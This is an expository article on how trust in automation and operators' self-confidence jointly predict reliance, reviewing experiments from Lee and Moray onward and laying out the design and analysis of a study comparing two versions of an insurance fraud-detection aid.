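*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, in which each operator completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training. Operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault, but changes in trust did not always match changes in use. Lee and Moray therefore suggested that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on both trust in the automatic controllers and confidence in controlling the system by hand.

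They tested this in an experiment published in 1994. *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) describes it in detail. Once the operators knew the plant, faults began to affect the juice pump. Operators did better to leave the pump on automatic when a fault affected only manual control, and to take over when it affected only automatic control. They rated their trust and self-confidence separately for each pump and the heater, using their own definitions of both words because the researchers gave none.

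When manual control failed, operators became less confident in themselves, trusted the automation more and used it more. Operators who mostly used automatic control generally rated their trust above their self-confidence, while those who mostly used manual control generally rated it below. For both pumps and for the heater, the difference between the two ratings correlated with use of automatic control.

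Operators sometimes worked by hand even though they trusted the automation more than themselves. This happened in 25 percent of the early trials and 13 percent of the later ones. Lee and Moray thought these operators might have been exploring to see what would happen.

In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that trust, self-confidence and individual biases together explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. But the trust and self-confidence ratings account for only part of this. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) point out that use also depended on how much the operator had used automatic control before. If people rarely switch,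 a model can predict their use well from what they did last time, even without their ratings.

### The rule as a formula

The rule that researchers drew from these experiments is that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. "Tend to" suggests a probability that rises with the difference, which a logistic function can describe:

probability of use = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (T − C − b)))

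Here T is trust, C is self-confidence and e is about 2.718. The value of k determines how steeply the probability rises, and b is the difference at which automatic and manual control are equally likely.

Gao and Lee fitted this curve to the behaviour of simulated operators and obtained k = 5.13 and b = −0.09. The negative b indicates a slight preference for automation. When trust and self-confidence are equal, the formula gives a 61 percent chance of using the automation.

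Suppose these values also held for Dana and Marek, and that both could switch the aid on or off for each claim. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 puts their ratings (5 out of 7 for trust, and 6 and 2 for self-confidence) on a scale from 0 to 1. This is only an illustration, since nobody has fitted the curve to insurance assessors.

| | Dana | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Self-confidence | 0.83 | 0.17 |
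| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| Predicted use of the aid | 40% | 95% |

With equal trust, Marek would use the aid more than twice as often as Dana.

The curve also implies that trust matters more for confident people. If Dana's trust rose from 4 to 6 on the original scale, her predicted use would rise from 22 to 61 percent. The same change would raise Marek's only from 90 to 98 percent, because he would use the aid nearly all the time anyway. Williams and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a tracking task, where trust predicted use better among people with high self-confidence. The flat top of the curve can produce this pattern, so the result doesn't rule out simple subtraction.

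### Why people are slow to switch

The formula takes no account of what a person did a moment ago. Gao and Lee's full model does. It extends decision field theory, a mathematical account of how a preference builds up during a single decision, to a series of decisions. At each step:

1. The operator updates their beliefs about how well the automation works and how well they can do the job by hand.
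2. Trust moves part of the way towards the belief about the automation, and self-confidence moves part of the way towards the belief about manual control.
3. Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the operator's preference for automation.
4. The operator switches to manual control if the preference falls below a negative threshold, and back to automatic if it rises above the matching positive one.

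For trust, the second step is

new trust = (1 − w) × old trust + w × belief + random variation

and self-confidence follows the same formula. The smaller w is, the more of the old attitude carries over to the next decision. Gao and Lee used a w of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.27.

In an invented example without the random variation, the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.5. The automation's capability is 0.9 when it works and 0.1 when it is faulty, and the operator always judges this capability correctly.

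| Step | Automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working | 0.90 | 0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 | Faulty | 0.50 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | Faulty | 0.30 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | Faulty | 0.20 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 | Repaired | 0.55 | 0.05 | Manual |
| 5 | Repaired | 0.73 | 0.23 | Manual |
| 6 | Repaired | 0.81 | 0.31 | Automatic |

This reluctance to change is called inertia. At step 2 the operator still uses the automation even though they trust it less than themselves, and at steps 4 and 5 they still work by hand even though they trust it more. A researcher who compared the ratings with the behaviour would count all three steps as exceptions to the rule. Inertia could explain some of the exceptions in the pasteurization plant, but exploration better explains why they became rarer with experience.

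Operators return to automation even more slowly if they can see how well it works only while using it. An air traffic controller can watch the radar without acting on it, but someone who sorts pages by hand doesn't learn how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works. Gao and Lee's simulations showed this slower return after a repair. The difference in what operators can see might explain why trust recovered after faults in some experiments but not in others.

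Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a similar plant in four-minute trials. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in how much operators used automatic control, depending on the condition. This is only weak evidence that it would predict other people's behavior well, because Gao and Lee had chosen some of its values to fit the same data.

The fits with other values are more informative. In one condition, removing the threshold reduced the fit from 79 to 6 percent, because the simulated operators switched back and forth within trials, whereas real ones mostly stayed with one kind of control. Setting w to 1, so that trust and self-confidence immediately matched the operator's beliefs, reduced the fit only to 77 percent. The beliefs still lagged behind the facts, so some carry-over remained, but the data support a reluctance to switch more clearly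 than gradual changes in trust.

### What subtraction assumes

Subtracting one rating from the other assumes that a point of trust counts as much as a point of self-confidence, which may not be true. Someone who thinks it arrogant to give themselves a 7 may still give one to a machine, and even people who use both scales the same way may give more weight to trust or to self-confidence when deciding whether to rely on the system.

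A regression that estimates a separate weight for each rating can test this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β₁ × T + β₂ × C

where p is the probability of using the automation. The subtraction rule is the special case in which β₂ equals −β₁. If β₂ is close to zero, self-confidence hardly matters.

A correlation between the difference score and use is not enough to support the rule. Suppose trust correlates with use at 0.40, self-confidence is unrelated to both, and the two ratings have equal variance. The difference score would still correlate with use at 0.28, only because it contains trust.

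Drzakowski, who later published under the name Merritt, estimated separate weights for trust and self-confidence in a luggage-screening experiment. Her 253 participants searched X-ray images for guns and knives for 20 minutes and earned points for speed and accuracy. They could have an automatic detector scan each bag. The detector was right 85 percent of the time for some participants. For the others, it was right 65 percent of the time and often broke down. To raise or lower participants' self-efficacy, Drzakowski told them after a practice round that they had been right on either 90 or 45 percent of the bags, whatever their real score.

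The detector was optional for about half of the participants. Among these 129 people, an ordinary linear regression gave the following results, with trust rated before the task:

| Predictor of detector use | Standardized weight | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.32 | below 0.01 |
| Self-efficacy | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| Trust × self-efficacy | −0.61 | 0.33 |

Neither self-efficacy nor the interaction had a significant effect. The lack of a significant interaction is little evidence against the subtraction rule, which requires each rating to have its own effect but doesn't multiply the two. The weak effect of self-efficacy is stronger evidence against the rule, although a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the data are still compatible with equal and opposite weights for the two ratings.

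The experiment was also a weak test of self-efficacy's effect. The false feedback produced similar average self-efficacy scores, 3.20 and 3.50 on a five-point scale, and most people used the detector rarely, perhaps because each scan took five seconds. The results suggest that self-efficacy mattered less than trust in this task, but not that it had no effect.

### Route planning and truck dispatching

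Other experiments fit the rule better. Patton describes one by de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003), in which participants planned routes and could choose to use an automated aid. They used the aid more when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and when it was more reliable. People who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use it than those who planned well. Riley (1995) also found that people's confidence in their own performance influenced their use of automation, although that confidence did not accurately reflect how well they performed. People therefore seem to compare their trust in automation with their perceived ability, which may be far from their actual ability.

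In the first of Patton's own experiments, about 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled with packages and also matched package codes. An alert that was 86 percent reliable could signal when a truck was full. The students chose twice whether to have the alert on for the next block of work. Those who never chose it trusted it least and were the most confident in themselves. Students who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice, but were more confident in their own ability.

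Applied strictly, though, the rule underestimates how many students used the alert. Self-confidence averaged about 6.4 on a ten-point scale and trust about 5.4, so most students should have refused the alert, but 55 to 60 percent turned it on. The b in the logistic formula allows for such a preference, but researchers have to estimate it for each task. A visual alert is little trouble to leave on, so people may want it even if they expect to outperform it.

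Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) likewise found that people who trusted automation less than they trusted themselves did not always work by hand. A probability curve allows for this, and for some differences between people. Parasuraman and Riley warned that large individual differences, and interactions between influences such as trust, workload and risk, make automation use hard to predict.

### Trust and self-confidence influence each other

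Gao and Lee's model updates trust only from what the automation does, and self-confidence only from what the person does. But in the 1994 experiment, trust in the automatic pump rose when manual control failed, even though the automation had not improved.

Yang and colleagues tested for such a contrast with 75 people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid. Trust rose more after a correct recommendation if the person's first answer had been wrong. It fell more after an incorrect recommendation if the first answer had been right, but this difference was only marginally significant.

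A person's own success can change the difference between trust and self-confidence in two ways, by raising self-confidence and by making the aid's errors look worse. This makes the separate regression weights for trust and self-confidence harder to interpret. The weight for self-confidence describes how reliance changes with self-confidence when trust stays the same, but an event that changes one may well change the other.

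Self-confidence may also affect how well people judge an aid. In one online experiment, people decided 300 times whether a picture was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid whose reliability changed every 50 trials. Reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for another. Trust declined in both groups, but it rose as the aid improved in a later group whose aid started at 70 percent. Trust followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so confident people may have felt more able to notice the aid's mistakes.

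The researchers did not measure reliance directly. But in the group whose aid improved from 50 percent, accuracy rose while trust fell, so people were probably still following the aid on some trials.

### Asking generative AI for advice

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* offers the clearest support for giving trust and self-confidence equal and opposite weights. In its first experiment, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each one, they rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in the AI's help. They could then press a button to see an AI-written plan, which they did for 81 percent of the events.

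The odds of asking for advice were about 5.2 times as high when confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and lower by a factor of about 5.4 when self-confidence was one standard deviation higher. The two did not interact significantly. These figures are per standard deviation, so subtracting one raw rating from the other would give both equal weight only if they varied by the same amount.

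The ratings were much less closely related to what people did with the advice. The researchers measured reliance by how similar a participant's plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance was lower among people who were confident in themselves and higher among those confident in the AI, but a difference of one standard deviation in either rating corresponded to a difference of only 0.02 to 0.03 in similarity. When people had asked for advice, more than half of their plans were over 80 percent similar to the AI's.

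### Confidence in a single answer

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, the odds of switching to its answer were 42 percent lower for each extra point of confidence. For example, if people with a confidence of 2 switched half the time, those with a confidence of 4 would switch about a quarter of the time.

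This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and it does not show that confidence itself stopped people from switching. Some puzzles were probably easier than others. People would have been more confident on the easier ones and more often right, so they would have had good reason to keep their answers.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked whether changing people's confidence could improve their reliance. Their 121 participants read summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. They answered on a slider from −100 to 100, and the distance from zero served as their confidence. They then saw an AI prediction, described as either 51 or 80 percent accurate, and answered again. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's prediction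 when it differed from their own:

| | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| More confident in their answer | 16% | 30% |
| Less confident in their answer | 40% | 45% |

People followed a nearly useless AI when they were unsure more often than they followed a good one when they were confident. The AI's stated accuracy made a clear difference only when they were confident. A curve that flattens near 100 percent can't explain this, because 45 percent is far below that level. If the difference is not due to chance, people may do something more complicated than subtracting self-confidence from trust, such as paying little attention to the AI's accuracy when they have no firm view of their own.

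The slider also exaggerates the effect of confidence. If one person starts at 10 and another at 90, and both move 20 points towards the AI, only the first changes their prediction. So only the first would count as having accepted the AI's advice, even though it could have influenced both equally.

Takayanagi and colleagues report that shaping confidence could improve the performance of people and AI together by nearly 50 percent. That figure does not come from an experiment in which they shaped anyone's confidence. They compared decisions that people had made with high and low confidence:

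| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's prediction when it was right | 28% | 41% |
| Accepted the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 21% | 43% |

The 48 percent gain is a relative increase, calculated from unrounded figures. The absolute increase is only 13 percentage points, from 28 to 41 percent. The gain applies only when the person and the AI disagree, and the estimate is based on the assumption that a confident person who became less confident would behave like the people who were unsure.

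A bigger problem is that the plan requires lowering people's confidence when the AI is right and raising it when the AI is wrong. A designer who could tell these cases apart would not need to change anyone's confidence, because the system could just show the right answer. Lowering everyone's confidence would lead people to accept more wrong predictions as well as more right ones.

### Why both ratings need to be calibrated

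A person who compares trust with self-confidence can choose badly if either is wrong. Suppose the fraud aid judges 90 percent of claims correctly and Dana judges 80 percent correctly without it. If she uses whichever she expects to be better, four possible pairs of expectations lead to these results:

| Expected accuracy of the aid | Expected accuracy of Dana | Her choice | Claims judged correctly |
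|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | Use the aid | 90% |
| 90% | 92% | Work alone | 80% |
| 75% | 80% | Work alone | 80% |
| 75% | 70% | Use the aid | 90% |

In the second row, Dana's trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated, but she does 10 percentage points worse because she is overconfident. Telling her more about the aid would not help. In the third row, she judges herself correctly but underrates the aid, so she needs to know more about it. In the last row, she underrates both herself and the aid but still chooses well, only because the two errors largely cancel out.

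Accurate averages may not be enough either. Suppose instead that the aid is right on 95 percent of car accidents but only 60 percent of water damage claims, while Dana is right on 80 percent of both, and that the two types are equally common. The aid's average is 77.5 percent, so if she compared only averages, she would never use it and would get 80 percent right. Using it only for car accidents would raise that to 87.5 percent, but to do so she needs to know where the aid is weak as well as how good it is overall.

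People often lack this knowledge. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people who were unsure accepted wrong predictions about as often as right ones. In the event-planning experiment, the researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who had asked for advice included that step in 15 percent of their plans, compared with 30 percent for people who had not. How confident people were in themselves or in the AI did not predict whether they included it.

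### Why ratings after use cannot show what caused reliance

A rating given after use may reflect the effects of reliance as well as its causes. Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation leads people to trust it, because they want to trust what they depend on. People who use a system also see more of it, and may think better or worse of it as a result.

To test this, the second experiment on planning events showed an AI plan for two of the four events to about half of the 300 participants, chosen at random. Afterwards, these participants were more confident in the AI than the others, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for people who had started with average confidence in it. They had not chosen to see the plans, so the difference cannot have arisen because people with more faith in AI were more likely to ask for them. In a survey carried out only after use, the same effect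 would make users look more trusting than non-users, even if trust had not influenced their decision to use the AI.

The researchers describe the effect on self-confidence as a boost, but their figures show no difference for people who began with average self-confidence. Advice slightly raised ratings for people who had started low and slightly lowered them for people who had started high. It had no detectable effect on either kind of confidence by the fourth event, which everyone planned without AI. The change may therefore be short-lived, but it would still affect answers to a questionnaire given straight after use.

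In the first experiment, when people could choose whether to get advice, those who asked for it ended up more confident in the AI and those who declined ended up more confident in themselves, even after the analysis allowed for their earlier ratings. Both changes make the rule look stronger when people give their ratings after choosing. Patton's truck experiment therefore calls for caution, because students rated their trust and self-confidence after they had made each choice and completed the block. Patton used this order so that the questions would not influence the choice.

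Drzakowski's luggage experiment shows how much it can matter when trust is measured. For 124 participants, the detector scanned every bag automatically, and they decided only whether to agree with it. Trust before the task hardly predicted how often they disagreed, with a standardized weight of −0.12 that was not significant. Trust after the task had a weight of −0.54. People may have noticed the detector's mistakes, disagreed with it and then trusted it less. That is at least as likely as distrust making them reject its advice, which is what a researcher with only the later rating might conclude. The earlier rating may also have been a weak predictor because people had seen only a one-minute demonstration.

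If people give the rating before they use the system, their reliance on it cannot have caused the rating, but something else may still have caused both. For example, a professional party planner may rate their self-confidence highly and decline the AI's help simply because they already have a plan from a previous party.

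## Designing and analysing a post-use study

Ratings that people give after using a system can be effects of reliance as well as causes of it, so a researcher has to decide before the study begins what participants will do and in what order. Suppose Dana and Marek's employer hires a researcher to compare two versions of the fraud aid so that it can choose one. The first version shows only a verdict on each claim, and the second adds a short explanation from a language model.

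### The session

The researcher recruits 200 assessors and assigns half of them to each version at random, so that those who already like AI do not end up mostly with the explanations. Each session has six steps:

1. Assessors judge 20 claims alone and rate their self-confidence.
2. They read a one-page description of the aid and answer a single question about how much they expect to trust it.
3. They judge 60 claims with the aid and answer the same trust question after every ten.
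4. They complete the questionnaire.
5. They predict the aid's verdicts on 20 new claims.
6. They judge 20 more claims with the aid switched off.

Investigators have already settled all of these claims, so the researcher knows which were fraudulent. The aid normally gets 90 percent of claims right, which would mean only about six errors in step 3. The researcher therefore chooses claims so that the aid makes 12 errors, two in each block of ten. Assessors will probably trust the aid less than they would at work, but both versions make the same errors, so the comparison between them is still fair.

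The 60 claims include car accidents, water damage, thefts and fires. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a person has met, not only by time or distance. Assessors would learn less about where the aid fails from 60 car accident claims, even though these would take just as long to assess.

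Participants do not find out whether a verdict was right. At work they would wait months to learn this, so their ratings should reflect only the errors they notice themselves.

### The log of reliance

In step 3, assessors record their own judgement of each claim before they see the aid's verdict, and then give a final one. The software stores both, along with the time taken and whether the assessor opened the explanation. Here are four possible entries:

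| First judgement | Aid's verdict | Final judgement | Truth | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud | The aid helped |
| Honest | Fraud | Fraud | Honest | Over-reliance |
| Honest | Fraud | Honest | Fraud | Under-reliance |
| Fraud | Fraud | Fraud | Honest | Unclear, since the assessor already agreed with the aid |

Without the first judgement, the last entry would look the same as the case of over-reliance. But asking for that judgement may make people think harder than usual, so the employer should expect somewhat more over-reliance at work than in the study.

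The researcher also has to analyse the aid's correct and incorrect verdicts separately, because overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Participants checked them with the help of the whole article, the three most relevant passages, or an explanation from a language model. The third row of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages.

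| | Whole article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 59% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also accepted nearly all of the correct ones, which offset those errors. This pattern would matter to an insurer that loses money on every missed fraud.

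### The questionnaire

The table also shows why a trust item should name what people are trusting. The explanations raised trust in the AI's answers but not in the supporting information. If the items had asked about "the system", some people might have rated the answers and others the explanations. Only trust in the answers was related to how many answers people accepted (a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.06 for trust in the supporting information). But people gave both ratings at the end, and Irons and colleagues acknowledge that those who had accepted many answers may have inferred from that that the AI was accurate.

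The questionnaire for the fraud aid has a block for each construct and an extra one for trust in the explanations:

| Block | Scale | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid's verdicts | Jian | The fraud aid is reliable | 12 |
| Satisfaction with the aid | Van der Laan | Pleasant or unpleasant | 9 |
| Self-rated understanding | PSP | I can tell which verdicts the aid is likely to give | 6 |
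| Self-confidence | Written for this study | Without the aid, I can tell whether a claim is fraudulent when the witnesses disagree (0 to 100) | 3 |
| Trust in the explanations | S-TIAS | I could trust the explanations | 3 |

Above the Jian items, the researcher tells assessors to think of the verdicts and not the explanations. The items themselves then need no change except the name of the system. Only half of the assessors see explanations, so the questions about explanations come last, where they cannot influence any answers that the researcher compares between the groups.

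The items on self-rated understanding form their own block and do not count towards the trust score. The Jian item on familiarity is an exception, so the researcher calculates the trust score with and without it.

The negative items in the Jian scale help to reveal careless answers. Someone who gives a 7 to all 12 items has called the aid both completely reliable and completely deceptive, and probably did not read them. People can sincerely report a milder mixture of trust and distrust, so the researcher should not exclude them for it. The PSP and S-TIAS items are all positive. Adding negative items would improve the balance, but the researcher would no longer be using the published scales.

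### One rating at the end or several along the way

A final rating can miss events that mattered at the time. In one driving-simulator experiment, 31 people rode in a car that drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. They rated their trust 12 times on a shortened Jian scale. For about half of them, the automation malfunctioned midway and the car stopped at the side of the road.

| When people gave the rating | No malfunction | Malfunction |
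|---|---|---|
| Before the malfunction | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| Just after it | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| After the next overtaking manoeuvre | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| After the last overtaking manoeuvre | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| At the very end | 5.02 | 5.50 |

Trust fell after the malfunction but recovered by the next rating, so a single rating after the last manoeuvre would not have shown the drop.

The drop at the end has a different cause. The car asked the driver to take over twice. The first request came early, and average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28, then returned to 5.52. The second came after the last manoeuvre, and trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47, then to 5.27 at the final rating. The researchers interpret this as more lasting damage, but the study ended too early to show whether trust would recover. For people whose car had never malfunctioned, the final rating of 5.02 was well below their average of 5.43 over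 the seven overtaking manoeuvres.

Prior knowledge can also affect trust. In a second experiment with 47 people, some learned in advance why malfunctions happen and practised with one. After a malfunction, their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among people without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13. These groups had only 12 and 11 members, but the result is a good reason to give every assessor the same description of the fraud aid.

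Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, compared a traditional trust rating at the end of a session with the average "area under the trust curve". To calculate this average, a researcher plots the trust ratings from the session against time, joins the points, and divides the area under the line by the length of the session. Yang and colleagues concluded that this average represents trust over the whole session better than the final rating does.

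The final rating may still be more useful for predicting what people will do next, since it is closest to the attitude they leave with, so the researcher in the sample study reports both. Six ratings are a compromise, because asking after every claim would give a more detailed curve but would interrupt the work and keep reminding assessors to wonder whether they trust the aid.

Errors near the end need care because an error affects trust more than a success does. In the 2021 experiment on recognising pictures, Yang and colleagues found that a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, while a correct one raised it by only 1 to 2. The drop after a wrong recommendation was larger if the person's own final answer was also wrong. The researcher therefore shuffles the claims within each block, so that neither version of the aid is more likely to have failed just before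 the questionnaire.

The trust curve also cannot replace the log of users' decisions. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) points out that a change in trust may not coincide with a decision to rely on a machine, because the decision also depends on the state of the task. For example, an assessor may lose trust at claim 31 but keep accepting the system's verdicts until she reaches a claim she has time to check.

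### Changing a published scale

A systematic review of 44 articles on trust in automation found that 41 percent used measures the researchers had defined themselves, and 75 percent relied on ratings alone. Adapting an existing scale also has risks. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025), which covers changes to the Jian scale, warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering its components.

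Replacing the statement "The system provides security", which sounds odd for a fraud aid, with "The aid saves me time" could change the trust score without any change in trust. If assessors rated the new statement at 6 and would have rated the old one at 3, the average of the seven positive items would rise by 0.43 points. The researcher could still compare the two groups, because both would answer the same form, but could not compare their scores with those from other studies. The published evidence of validity would also no longer fully apply. Because the new statement is closer to satisfaction, trust and satisfaction would correlate more strongly than with the original statement.

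Even well-known scales give different scores for the same experience. Yang and colleagues asked people to rate their trust after the last of 40 trials and then to complete two longer questionnaires. All scores are out of 100:

| Reliability of the aid | Single question | Jian | Muir and Moray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

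Trust scores for the 80 percent reliable aid fell by nearly 20 points in a few minutes because the questions had changed. In the sample study, the researcher should therefore not plot the final Jian score as the last point on a curve of single ratings.

The driving experiment has a smaller version of this problem. People answered five trust items at eight of the 12 ratings and seven at the other four, which included the rating just after the malfunction and the final one. If the averages include the two extra items, those items could account for part of either drop. They cannot explain most of the drop after the malfunction, because people whose car worked normally answered the same seven items at that point and their trust fell by only 0.11. The final rating has no such check, although trust had already begun to fall while people were answering the five-item version.

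Some changes to a scale are unavoidable, such as a translation or a new name for the system. *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction* (Akyurt, 2026) reviews 63 recent studies, and the basic facts to extract from them included whether all of a scale's items were present and whether the researchers had adapted any. A report should state both, and print the items and the answer options in full.

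### Ratings before the prediction test

Assessors take the prediction test after the questionnaire because the test can change how they rate themselves. An assessor who has just struggled to predict 20 verdicts will probably rate their understanding lower, much as people lose confidence in their understanding of a zipper when they have to explain how it works. That rating might be more accurate, but it would not measure how well assessors felt they understood the aid after ordinary use.

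The questionnaire can also influence the test, since an item about whether the aid follows a consistent pattern may prompt someone to look for one. This risk is smaller because the items don't describe what the aid does. To measure how much the test affects people's view of their own understanding, the researcher can repeat one understanding item afterwards.

The four blocks that everyone completes appear in a random order. An annoyed assessor who starts with the satisfaction block may carry the annoyance into the trust block. Random order does not prevent this, but it keeps the same block from always being affected.

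The assessors work through the unaided claims last, soon after rating their self-confidence. Comparing these results with those for the 20 claims from step 1 shows whether the assessors became better or worse at working alone, and whether their self-confidence changed to match. To keep the comparison fair, half of the assessors start with one set of 20 claims and half with the other. Practice or tiredness could still explain a change that both groups share, so the researcher would need a third group that works without the aid to measure the effect of using it at all.

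### How many people and how many tests

The researcher plans to compare the two versions on six outcomes: trust, satisfaction, self-rated understanding, the prediction score, self-confidence, and the share of the aid's errors that assessors accepted. If the versions did not differ and the outcomes were unrelated, testing each outcome at the 5 percent level would give a 26 percent chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶). If the outcomes are related, the chance is smaller but usually still well above 5 percent.

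Holm's method keeps the overall chance at 5 percent or less. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by 6, the next with 0.05 divided by 5, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Here are some invented results:

| Outcome | p-value | Limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Aid's errors accepted | 0.006 | 0.0100 | Yes |
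| Trust | 0.020 | 0.0125 | No |
| Self-rated understanding | 0.030 | Not tested | No |
| Prediction score | 0.400 | Not tested | No |
| Self-confidence | 0.700 | Not tested | No |

Without the correction, the researcher would have reported four differences. If the assessors with explanations were more satisfied but also accepted more errors, the employer would have good reason to reject the version with explanations. The explanations may still have changed trust despite the result for that measure, so the researcher should also report the estimated difference and its confidence interval.

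The correction is also the reason for recruiting 200 people. A study with one outcome needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Having the same chance under the strictest of the six limits requires about 100 in each group.

Ratings from before use can reduce the number of people needed. In the driving-assistant study, trust before use correlated with trust after use at 0.61. If the first trust question correlated as strongly with the final trust score, including it in the analysis would give about the same precision for trust with 63 people per group as with 100 without it. Assessors have to answer that question before they find out which version they will use, or their answer may already reflect the explanations. Satisfaction has no such baseline because assessors have not yet tried the aid.

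A sample of 200 people is adequate for a factor analysis, but not large. The researcher can use it to check a structure stated in advance, such as the two factors of the Jian scale, but should not derive a new structure from all 33 items. The analysis should also allow for the difference between the groups. If explanations raised both trust and satisfaction, combining the groups would make the two scales look more closely related than they are among people who used the same version.

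### Why not to average the four scores

Combining the four ratings into a single number, as a manager may request, can hide differences between users. Dana rated trust at 5, satisfaction at 3, understanding at 5 and self-confidence at 6, while Marek's ratings were 5, 6, 6 and 2. Both average 4.75, but Dana needs a better interface and Marek needs training.

Averaging also treats higher scores as always better. High satisfaction is usually good, but high trust in a poor aid is not, nor is high self-confidence when the user is a poor assessor. If the aid became less reliable and users rightly trusted it less, their average would fall, wrongly suggesting a problem with the users.

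*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that combines several such measures while people use it. Its "human trust" score combines ratings of reliability, predictability and self-confidence with whether the user accepts the chatbot's output. Acceptance gets about 85 percent of the weight. A single score is convenient for triggering a warning when a user seems to trust the chatbot too much. But a user who accepts everything because a deadline is close would appear very trusting. Researchers also could not use the score to test whether trust leads to reliance, because the score mostly measures reliance.

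### A survey from October 2026

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* describes a study with a similar range of measures. Twenty professionals at a technology company spent 30 minutes using an AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They then spent another 30 minutes on two related tasks without AI, completed a survey, and took part in an interview.

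Several of the study's design choices were good. Participants answered identically worded questions about trust and self-confidence before and after the session. They rated their confidence in their own ability at seven skills, such as data visualization, and separately rated their confidence in an AI agent's ability at the same skills. Adding "without AI" to the question about their own ability would have made it clearer. After participants had rated their own understanding, the researchers tested it in the interview with five questions, such as which data the model used. Two designers who had handed in complete work scored zero on this test.

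Two of the researchers coded each session on a five-level scale of human involvement, rather than relying on participants' own accounts of how much they delegated. Participants with little data-science expertise had described themselves as about one level more involved, on average, than the coders judged them to be. The gap may be partly due to the question, which was about participants' typical work rather than this unfamiliar task.

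The trust items are weaker because they are about generative AI or AI agents in general, so even the post-session answers do not measure trust in the agent people had just used. The trust score also averages two items on trust with two on comfort with delegating, which is closer to an intention to rely on AI than to trust. The expertise measure has a similar problem, since seven of its 28 items are about how often people use AI for data work. Frequent users of AI probably trust it more, which could explain part of the correlation of 0.51 between expertise and trust.

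People rated their understanding of the finished work, not of the agent. This suits the researchers' question, but it gives little evidence of whether people could predict what the agent would do next. They also worked for half an hour without AI before rating their satisfaction with how they had used it. If they found that half hour hard, they may have remembered the AI more fondly.

With 20 participants, the correlations are very uncertain. Trust before the session correlated at 0.53 with satisfaction afterwards, but the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers compared trust with at least eight outcomes. With Holm's correction for that many comparisons, its correlations with confidence in the output (p = 0.001) and engagement (p = 0.003) would remain significant, but those with satisfaction (p = 0.017) and self-rated success (p = 0.048) would not. The researchers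 describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

The researchers could have improved the study with almost no extra work by asking participants about "the agent you used today" and by giving them those questions before the tasks without AI. A larger sample would also have helped, but it would have taken much more work because each session lasted two hours and the researchers coded every one by hand.
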